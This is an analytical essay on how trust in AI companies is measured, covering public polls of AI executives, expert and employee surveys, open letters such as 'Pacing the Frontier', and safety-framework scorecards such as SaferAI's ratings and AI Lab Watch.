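| Executive | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net, all respondents | Net, those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | −13 | −16 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 31% | 18% | 28% | −10 | −22 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 50% | 12% | 13% | −1 | −3 |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 45% | 18% | 12% | +6 | +20 |

Altman rates three points above Musk among all respondents, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but below him among those who took a side. Excluding the other respondents lowers Altman's figure by 12 points and Musk's by only three, because most people have an opinion of Musk. Verasight also introduced Musk as the head of Tesla, SpaceX and X, without mentioning xAI, so his figures may have very little to do with AI.

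All respondents are the right base for estimating how widely a company has moral standing, because someone who has never heard of Anthropic can't be taking its word on safety out of respect for its principles. Counting only respondents who know the company is better for finding out whether those people respect it, but the result doesn't show what everyone else would think if they learned about the company.

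### Distrusting someone you have never heard of

In August 2026 CNBC published the Generation Lab survey of 1,088 young Americans about nine technology leaders. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" TechSpot reports that 31% trusted Altman, 29% trusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 24% trusted Amodei. The shares who did not trust them were 69%, 71% and about 76%, respectively.

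Each pair again adds up to 100%. Generation Lab may have made everyone choose between "trust" and "don't trust", or it may have asked people to pick the leaders they trusted and counted everyone else as distrustful. Under either method, "don't trust" includes people who had never heard of the person. Alternatively, Generation Lab may have removed those people before calculating the percentages. It is unclear from the published reports which method it used.

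Comparison with other polls makes the third possibility look less likely. Amodei had a better net score than Altman in Verasight's survey and in co/efficient's (−33 to Altman's −51). He did worse than Altman only in the CNBC survey. Huang had a positive score in Verasight's survey, yet Financial Express reports that around 70% of CNBC's respondents distrusted him. If Generation Lab counted executives as distrusted when respondents didn't know them, the less famous men would score lower in this way. But young adults may have different opinions, and a person can like an executive without trusting him on AI.

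The effect could be large. Suppose that half of CNBC's respondents did not know Amodei and 31% did not know Altman, as in Verasight's sample of all adults, and that all of them ended up under "don't trust". Then 48% of those who knew Amodei would have trusted him, compared with 45% of those who knew Altman, reversing their order. The true shares for people under 35 may differ. Still, the survey can't support a headline that 76% of young Americans distrust Amodei. It would be safer to report that 24% said they trusted him.

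Respondents' unfamiliarity with some names doesn't explain all the disagreement between polls of executives' popularity. In June 2025 the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, reported a net favourability of −59 for Zuckerberg and −36 for Altman. Six months later Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 voters for the same group. The results, in Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), work out at about −15 for Zuckerberg and −4 for Altman. By May 2026 a co/efficient poll put Zuckerberg at −66.

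Zuckerberg is famous, so it is hard to believe that his standing rose by 44 points in six months and then fell by 51 in the next five. Much of the swing must come from differences in sampling or in how hard the pollsters pressed people for an opinion. Readers should therefore compare executives only within a single poll. The order within each poll is steadier, since Altman did better than Zuckerberg in all three of these polls and, by two points, in CNBC's.

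Ratings of an executive are also a poor measure of how people see the company. Voters in co/efficient's survey viewed all eight executives negatively, including Satya Nadella at −3, although Microsoft was among the companies they liked. *Big Tech CEOs*, by the reputation consultancy Caliber, reports that Musk and Zuckerberg were the only technology chiefs whom at least half of Americans could match to their companies. Both scored worse than their companies, Tesla and Meta.

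### Goodwill from other products

People who do recognise a company often know it for something unrelated to AI safety. When Co/efficient also asked voters which company they trusted most in some older lines of business, 54% chose Google for online search, 34% chose Apple for phone privacy and 30% chose Microsoft for productivity software. Voters liked the firms whose shops, phones and office software they had used for years, and disliked the newcomers and the social media companies. They were not simply dividing AI developers from other companies, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models.

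Social media had a similar effect in an earlier poll. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports that the public trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than Meta, ByteDance and X, which people know mainly for their social networks. Co/efficient's item "X/xAI" makes this problem worse by combining a social network with an AI developer. Since so few voters have heard of xAI, most of those who answered were probably thinking of X.

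Google's share of voters was 54% on search but only 10% on responsible AI, so most voters who trusted it with search did not name it for responsible AI. Even those 10% may have chosen Google because it was the most familiar name on the list. A pollster could check this by comparing people who use a company's products with people who don't, although it would be hard to find many Americans who never use Google.

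### Screening out people who don't know the company

One remedy is to let people rate only the companies they know. The Harris Poll, an American polling firm, does this for the annual reputation ranking it produces with Axios. In May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, whereas Anthropic's differed by one point.

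According to Axios (2026), Harris first asks 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies named most often make the list. A second sample of 18,523 people then rates them, and respondents can rate only companies they say they are very or somewhat familiar with. Each company's score comes from about 325 people, whom Harris weights to resemble the adult population.

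Axios says each person rated three companies on seven aspects of reputation, but The Harris Poll says each person rated two companies on six. The Harris Poll's description fits the figure of 325 better, because two companies per person would give an average of 370 ratings per company, while three would give 556.

Anthropic's 15th place is hard to reconcile with the negative score that co/efficient found two months after Harris finished collecting its ratings. The screen alone can't explain the difference, because if Anthropic's score was −20 over all voters and 47% of them had heard of it, the formula above gives about −43 among those who had, which widens the gap. Perhaps many voters who had never heard of Anthropic rated it unfavourably anyway because co/efficient had presented it as an AI company. Harris's score also covers more than favourability, including a company's business trajectory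 and relevance, so fast growth could raise a company's rank without anyone thinking better of its principles. In 2026 Harris dropped "values" and "good causes" from the score but kept "trust" and "character".

A screen removes people who have no opinion, but it also hides how many of them there are, and a careful company that nobody has heard of never makes the list. The people who pass the screen may also be admirers. Caliber's *Few People Trust AI* reports very high scores for small companies such as Anthropic and Cohere among the few who know them, and concludes that smaller companies are more trusted than the technology giants. But Caliber thinks these few are mostly developers, researchers and other professionals who work with the companies' tools, so its evidence supports a narrower claim, that people close to the industry like small companies. Weighting by age or education can't fix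 this, because it can't supply the opinions of people who have never come across the company.

### Making people choose

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one company from a short list. This produces a clear winner and prevents people from giving every company the same low mark, but it doesn't record how strongly they feel or which company they would choose second. On co/efficient's question, a company that every voter considered the second most responsible of eight would score zero, the same as one that every voter considered the least responsible.

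In its June survey, Verasight came closer than the other pollsters to measuring deference. It asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular AI model was safe. Some 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Verasight then asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. This time 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

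Among all respondents, Anthropic did no better than AI companies in general, but among those who picked a side, it got 32% and the companies got 23%. This comparison is rough because different people picked a side on each question, and deciding whether one model is safe is a smaller power than having the final say.

### Brand trackers

Market researchers run brand trackers, which repeat the same questions about many brands at regular intervals. The long, consistent series of data is a great advantage, but companies commission trackers mainly to learn about customers. In a ranking by YouGov (2026), 33.7% of Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days liked or preferred ChatGPT most, and 6.1% chose Claude.

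Most of that gap probably reflects how many people use each product. Verasight's June figures imply that about 62% of recent users of AI tools had used ChatGPT and about 12% had used Claude. If YouGov's respondents were similar, roughly half of each product's users preferred it, with a slightly smaller share for Claude. Someone may prefer ChatGPT because it writes better emails, so neither figure shows whether users trust the company behind a product to test its models.

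A better poll would combine several of these methods. The pollster would first ask which companies people had heard of, then ask about a specific task, such as delaying a release that looked dangerous, and offer "I don't know enough to say" as an answer. The results would include the share of people who had heard of each company, and its score both among all respondents and among those who had heard of it. The pollster could also ask people to rate an invented company, such as Moros, described only as an AI developer. Its score would show how people rate an AI company they know nothing about, which would provide a baseline for Anthropic's score.

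## Asking experts and company insiders

Most people who answer public polls know little about AI companies, so researchers have also surveyed people who know more. In the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of American AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Among the experts, the figure was 60% for those at colleges or universities but 39% for those at private companies. An expert survey's results can therefore depend heavily on whom the researchers count as an expert.

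### Who counts as an expert

There is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so researchers start from the lists they can get. Conference authors are the easiest to list because their names are public. Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. A list from technical conferences alone would have missed many people who study AI's harms professionally.

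Lists of authors tend to overrepresent academics, who have to publish, while companies can keep their work secret. The engineer who runs a company's tests for weapons-making knowledge may never appear on one. Most authors also have no inside knowledge of the leading AI companies. A medical imaging specialist understands how a model learns, but knows about Anthropic's safety tests only from the published system card.

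Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, are better equipped to find the gaps in a system card. But people often enter that field because they think the danger is serious, so they are likely to judge companies strictly. Some work for AI companies or hope to, which may make them more lenient, and others depend on grants from donors who worry about AI. Governance specialists know the law and the companies' promises, but those who design regulation for a living have a reason to doubt self-regulation. Policy institutes that take money from a technology company also have an incentive to soften their criticism of that company.

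Company staff can see things that outsiders can't, such as a test that managers cut short. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and often own shares that would lose value if the public lost confidence in it. People who think the company is reckless are also less likely to take a job there.

Which group to ask depends on the question. Governance specialists can judge whether the commitments in a safety framework are sufficient, but usually only staff know whether the company keeps them under pressure.

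### What experts have told researchers

In an early survey, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how much they trusted specific named organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Trust was high in international and scientific organisations, moderate in most Western technology companies, and low in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. Respondents evidently distinguished between technology companies, although Facebook's low rating may owe more to its privacy scandals than to its work on AI. The results were published before ChatGPT was released and are now out of date.

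More recently, between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based experts online. It also surveyed 5,410 American adults that August.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
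| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but almost as likely to lack confidence in the companies. This suggests that questions about confidence in AI companies measure more than dislike of AI. Otherwise, the experts should have been much less distrustful than the public.

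The public and experts may be further apart than the first row suggests. When Pew asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third of the public was unsure, while 91% of experts chose one or the other. If the public was also less sure than experts about companies, a larger share of experts may have had confidence in them, even though similar shares of both groups lacked it.

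The finding that 55% of experts lack confidence in the companies also depends on who answered. If the few experts who worked elsewhere gave average answers, Pew's percentages imply about three university respondents for every company respondent. With equal numbers of each, the share would have fallen from a majority to just under 50%. The respondents' gender matters too, at least for optimism about AI. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men.

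Pew couldn't correct such imbalances by weighting, because no reliable figures exist for AI experts as a whole. McClain and colleagues warn that the results represent only the experts who responded.

Company experts are more confident than academics, perhaps because they know of careful work that academics never see, or perhaps because they work for a company and so think well of companies. Pew's figures can't settle this, but they are evidence against a third explanation, that company experts are more trusting in general, because both groups had similar confidence in the government.

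Pew's 39% figure covers experts at any private business, including firms that only use AI, so it doesn't isolate the views of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, about four in ten of these experts lacked confidence in a group that probably includes their own employer. Such criticism deserves more weight than praise would, because it goes against the speaker's interest. One expert at a private company told Pew's interviewers that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that this responsibility had much influence on what they pursued and how quickly they released it.

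University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report a sample of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they think is the largest of its kind. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, according to the UCL team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so the answers are about as old as Pew's.

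Tech Brew (2025) reports that in UCL's survey, 25% of researchers in industry thought AI companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. As in Pew's survey, people in industry were more favourable to companies, but the gap was only five points, and the question is more about copyright than safety.

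UCL also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", which avoids suggesting an answer. Karanam, a member of the team, says the replies were very different from the headlines about advanced AI threatening human existence. Experts who worry about different things will expect different conduct from companies, which makes it harder to interpret surveys that ask them whether companies are "responsible". According to Tech Brew, the UCL team also complains that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers. Quoting three famous scientists doesn't show what experts in general think, even if all three are well informed.

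### Open letters

A survey records disagreement as well as agreement, whereas an open letter includes only the signatures of people who accept its text. The letter can show that some insiders feel strongly enough to sign, but not how common their opinion is.

Eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two current or former Google DeepMind employees signed the 2024 letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They warned of a lack of safety oversight in the industry and called for more protection for whistleblowers. Thirteen people can't show what most staff thought, and there is no obvious way to turn them into a percentage, since the total would have to include everyone who had ever left the two companies. The letter is more useful as testimony from people who had worked inside the companies. If they were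 right that whistleblowers lacked protection, others who agreed with them may have kept quiet.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had many more signatories. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and by early August Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 on his weblog.

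Interpreting a count like this requires knowing how many people could have signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reports a rough estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
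| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Anthropic had about one and a half times as many signatories as OpenAI, and about three times as many per employee. The shares are approximate because Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for company names, so he may have included some comments that mention a company. The Google figure is the least reliable, because its denominator seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while an unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

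We also can't conclude that the other 96% disagreed. Some probably hadn't heard of the letter by the first evening, and others may have disliked its wording or worried about their jobs. The blogger thezvi suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The number of employees the organisers approached would be a better denominator. thezvi also found xAI conspicuously missing from the list, but this doesn't show whether its staff trust the company, because they could have left the letter unsigned out of either contentment or fear.

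The 546 signatories from Anthropic included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Staff may sign a letter their employer endorses because they agree with the company, or even to please it, so the signatures should not be counted as 546 complaints about Anthropic.

The text doesn't criticise the employers either. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asks no company to slow down now. It explains that every company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. An engineer could fully believe in her managers' principles and still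 sign because she expects a less careful rival to overtake her company if it pauses.

The letter does count against self-regulation, since its signatories think companies can't solve this problem alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that democratic processes rather than individual labs should decide the pace of progress, and he presented this as OpenAI's position. So an employee can trust a company without wanting the public to defer to it.

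It is also hard to tell exactly what the signatories believe. According to thezvi, who supports the letter, its wording was kept ambiguous so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, objects that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. People who disagree about how dangerous their employer's work is could therefore accept the same phrase.

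Letters reveal more about trust when the signatories make demands of their own employers. In another 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Yet Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes even these signatories as asking their leaders to "continue to refuse". They gave their employers credit for refusing so far, though they may have doubted the refusal would last.

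### Resignations

Employees who resign usually give up more than those who sign a letter, since they lose a salary and perhaps some shares. A resignation in protest is therefore strong evidence that one person has lost trust in the company, but much weaker evidence about that person's colleagues. People also leave for better offers or after quarrels, and may prefer to give a principled reason. Others may have serious concerns but have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

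Resignation counts should also be compared with the size of the team. Five departures in a year from a safety team of 200 could be ordinary turnover, but five from a team of eight would be alarming. Comparing the safety team's turnover with that of other teams at the same company would help show whether something was wrong with the safety work in particular. Resignations are most useful as evidence when they come with a specific allegation, such as that managers skipped a test, because a journalist or regulator can investigate it.

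Resignations can also distort later surveys of staff. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety staff distrust its leaders. Twenty of those 40 resign, and the company replaces them with people who trust its leaders. In the next survey, distrust falls from 40% to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind and the company is behaving as before.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

Most of the people who know a company's safety work best are employed by it or depend on it in some other way. Researchers who exclude them lose the best-informed respondents, but if they include them, readers can't tell how much of a favourable answer comes from knowledge and how much from loyalty or self-interest. Several remedies partly address this problem, but all have drawbacks.

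Anonymity makes it safer to criticise an employer. In akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, even though two of the main employers endorsed the letter. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have disliked publicity. But readers can't check an anonymous person's job or motives, so they have to trust the organiser to confirm that each one is a real employee. People who want to stay anonymous also have reason to leave out details that could identify them, such as a cancelled test that only three people knew about.

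Researchers can also ask respondents to declare their interests, including shares, grants and previous jobs, and then compare people with and without a stake in a company. A current job title may not reveal these interests, since one of the Google DeepMind signatories of the 2024 letter had previously worked at Anthropic. But every extra detail makes a respondent easier to identify. A declaration also doesn't show whether the interest affected the answer, and a shareholder who thinks a company is careful may be right.

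Reporting results separately for each employer would prevent a large company's staff from dominating the total, but it requires many respondents. Even with more than 1,000 people in its sample, Pew had too few experts from non-profits and government to report on them separately. By the usual formula for the margin of error, a pollster would need about 190 randomly chosen employees from each of two companies to detect a 10-point difference between them. If one in five people replied, she would have to invite about 950 at each company, which is roughly a sixth of Anthropic's staff by LinkedIn's count. Small groups also undermine anonymity. If all nine respondents from one company say they distrust its leaders, the leaders know how each of them answered.

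With enough respondents, separate reporting would let the pollster estimate the effect of loyalty. She could ask staff at several companies to rate the safety work of every company, including their own. If each group rated its own employer the most careful, at most one group could be right, and the average gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings would roughly indicate how far to discount the insiders' praise. She could also put the same questions to former employees, who have inside knowledge but no longer draw a salary from the company, although some still own shares and others bear grudges.

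## Scoring companies from their documents

Analysts can score companies from their published documents, which avoids the conflicts of interest that affect surveys of company staff. They draw up a fixed list of practices, look for each one in a company's documents and score it. Any reader can check the scores against the same documents. But analysts see only what the company chose to write down, and the company may not keep its promises.

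SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes some of the most detailed ratings of this kind. It scores companies' safety frameworks, which contain their promises about dangerous models. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026) covers 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

### How SaferAI builds a score

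SaferAI's researchers use 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company decides which dangers to look for, whether it searches for ones that nobody has thought of yet, and whether it works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
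- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable signs would show that a model had become too dangerous or its safeguards too weak.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves, such as protecting a model from theft, and how the company checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

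A researcher compares the company's framework with a checklist for each criterion and chooses one of seven marks. The mark is 0% for a practice the framework never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for thorough treatment with minor gaps. The top marks are 90% and 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scorers had treated the companies alike.

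One criterion is how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. For full marks, the company must repeat them both at fixed intervals and whenever it has scaled up its training by a certain amount, and must explain its choice. Anthropic, the only company to give both kinds of schedule, scored 100%. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Cohere scored 0%.

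OpenAI got zero because its framework contains no timetable for repeating the tests, so outsiders couldn't tell if the company had missed one. The zero doesn't mean that OpenAI never tests its models. It got 90%, the highest mark of any company, on a neighbouring criterion about whether testers try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

SaferAI multiplies each mark by a weight that reflects how important its researchers think the practice is. Test frequency counts for 25% of a group of criteria on monitoring capabilities. That group makes up 40% of the criteria on continuous monitoring, which make up half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the whole:

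0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Anthropic's full mark therefore adds 1.25 points to its overall score. Its lead over OpenAI, recalculated from the published marks and weights, is about 1.1 points. OpenAI would have come first if it had published an equally good timetable, even if it was already testing to that timetable and its testing stayed the same.

The table shows how some of the 12 companies scored on each part. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' commitments on each criterion.

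| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
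| Best of all 12 combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The ranking depends heavily on weighting all four parts equally. Without governance, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about three points, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 earned its governance marks with specific commitments, including a named risk committee and annual external audits, and there is no sign that the researchers favoured it. Still, a company has an advantage if the people grading its framework advised on writing it.

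Researchers can also disagree about a mark, since the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" isn't sharp. A 25-point disagreement on test frequency would change the overall score by only 0.3 points, and disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out. SaferAI's method can therefore distinguish Anthropic from Cohere with some confidence, but a one-point gap is too small to be meaningful.

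### What a low score means

SaferAI's researchers call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it is a third as safe as it ought to be. The best existing commitments combined would score only 54%, which means nearly half of the marks depend on commitments that no company has made.

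For example, none of the 12 companies states what probability of a given amount of harm it would accept. The paper gives an example of such a statement, a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million of damage in a year. xAI gives an amount of harm (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but no probability. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a limit on how often users get round them.

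Companies can defend some of this vagueness. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, so a company that commits to precise measures now may later find it chose the wrong ones. The SaferAI paper accepts that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help the company's own staff learn. But regulators and voters need definite commitments to hold the company to.

Vague wording is a bigger problem when a company ties its standards to those of its rivals. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and Meta also define some dangers relative to what other models can already do. If several companies follow such rules, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. But a company that kept to a fixed standard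 could lose business to the careless one without making the world any safer.

SaferAI also rewards detailed writing. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security, including the names of its encryption standards, and scored 74% for its measures against theft. xAI scored 0% because it states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The gap mainly reflects how much detail each company gave, though Amazon's security may well be better.

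The researchers also acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could earn a good mark for defining a clear danger threshold, even if the threshold were so high that a dangerous model would go on sale before reaching it. It could also earn marks for promising an external audit and then hire an auditor who knew little about AI. SaferAI is therefore mostly measuring a company's readiness to commit itself in writing. That readiness has some value, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps its written commitments.

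### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell

SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in TIME, in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with a "moderate" 2.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and the French company Mistral AI were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0. SaferAI's own account, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, reserves "strong" for grades above 4.

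The table converts that round's scores to percentages where possible. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Meta's first score as 14%. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in that round, which makes its score about 28%. Anthropic's 44% is 2.2 divided by 5.

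| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Revised paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44%, "moderate" | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28%, "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 14%, "very weak" | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI changed what it was scoring between the first two rounds, so the apparent decline at Anthropic and Google DeepMind does not necessarily show that they became less careful. In 2024 its researchers read everything relevant that a company had published, including system cards and research papers, but in 2025 they read only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework contains lasting commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once. Large companies also publish more, which could have given them an unfair advantage.

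To explain the change, the researchers cite a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's staff described open-ended attempts to make its models misbehave. SaferAI considered such work in 2024, but by 2025 counted it only if the company had written it into its framework. A company could therefore lose marks without withdrawing a promise or cancelling a test.

But the documents had changed too. Anthropic rewrote its framework later in October 2024, and SaferAI responded by lowering Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 on the old scale. That accounts for about six of the nine points Anthropic lost. The other three could come from the narrower scope, the new criteria or later revisions of the framework. So most of the fall seems to reflect a real change in what Anthropic had promised, assuming the old and new scales are equivalent.

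The causes of Google DeepMind's fall of about eight points are harder to separate. The narrower scope probably explains much of the drop, because scorecards that count research and model documentation rank the company well above Meta. Google DeepMind objected that the 2025 rating left out some of its safety efforts, and SaferAI had in fact chosen to exclude them. But as Semafor reports, the two rounds also used different versions of the companies' frameworks, so new wording in Google DeepMind's framework may explain some of the drop.

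Changes after July 2025 are easier to interpret because SaferAI kept its criteria fixed. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August it replaced that framework with one stating only that it "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI's score fell from 18% to 16%.

In September, Google DeepMind also weakened several commitments. Its old framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Yet its overall score stayed at 20%. One criterion on which it lost marks, checking that safeguards still work, counts for 2% of the total, so a 25-point drop there lowers the overall score by only half a point. Improvements elsewhere may have offset such losses. Because the overall score can stay the same when a company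 weakens its promises, readers need to compare the two documents to find such changes.

Anthropic's score fell from 35% to 34% in the same period, although the company had not replaced its framework. The score seems to have changed only because SaferAI's researchers reviewed their scores for every company whenever one of them published a new framework. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so the 34% applies to a document that is no longer in force.

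### One person's scorecard

For AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies on both what they were doing and what they had promised, as far as he could tell from public information. He worked alone, gave marks in several categories, and weighted the categories to produce an overall percentage. In May 2025 he rebuilt the site, rewrote its contents from scratch, and let readers click on a company, category or mark for details.

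Stein-Perlman's wider scope led to a very different score for Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI's researchers explain that Meta's framework describes threats in unusual detail and makes specific commitments to monitor models after release. Stein-Perlman's score covered much more than the framework. This makes AI Lab Watch the better guide to which company does more for safety, though SaferAI's ratings are more useful for holding Meta to its word.

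Some readers disliked the percentages. In the discussion below Stein-Perlman's announcement, Anders Lindström called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman told another reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, that the numbers were better than any existing alternative and that a more cautious presentation would convey less. The user habryka, who worked on the site's design, added that the numbers helped readers find the topics where companies differed most.

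Nobody in the discussion answered Lindström's question. SaferAI can partly answer it for its own scores, because it defines each mark in words and a reader can dispute a particular 50%. Its several researchers can also correct one another, while nobody can tell how far AI Lab Watch's percentages depend on one man's opinions. But removing the numbers would not remove the opinions, since Stein-Perlman would still have to decide which practices mattered enough to describe. His numbers are most believable when the gap between two companies' scores is large. An informed person who gives one company 20% and another 5% has probably noticed a real difference, even if neither figure means much by itself.

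Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect later changes. SaferAI still uses them for comparison in the 2026 revision of its paper.

### Other lists

In 2023, before most companies had a safety framework, fifteen researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored companies against 42 policies that the British government had recommended, and published their spreadsheet. No company scored above 82%. Meta got 48%. Google DeepMind got 75%, losing marks mainly because it had not yet published its policy on managing the risks of more capable models.

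Google DeepMind scored 75% in 2023 against a list of practices that the British government thought companies could reasonably adopt. In 2025 it scored 20% from SaferAI, which borrowed its standards from nuclear power and aviation. Because the standards differed, the drop is not evidence that the company's safety practices collapsed. A newspaper could make the industry look responsible or reckless by choosing which set of standards to cite.

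The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a grading rubric for safety frameworks in 2024. The rubric, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Graders must judge whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether the company is likely to follow it. These are better questions than whether a commitment is present, but they are much harder to answer, and informed graders could easily differ by a grade or two. The authors suggest surveying experts or giving the job to auditors. An auditor with access to the company could judge much that an outsider can't.

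The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on disclosure, and the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in its 2025 edition. As with SaferAI, the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to growing secrecy. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

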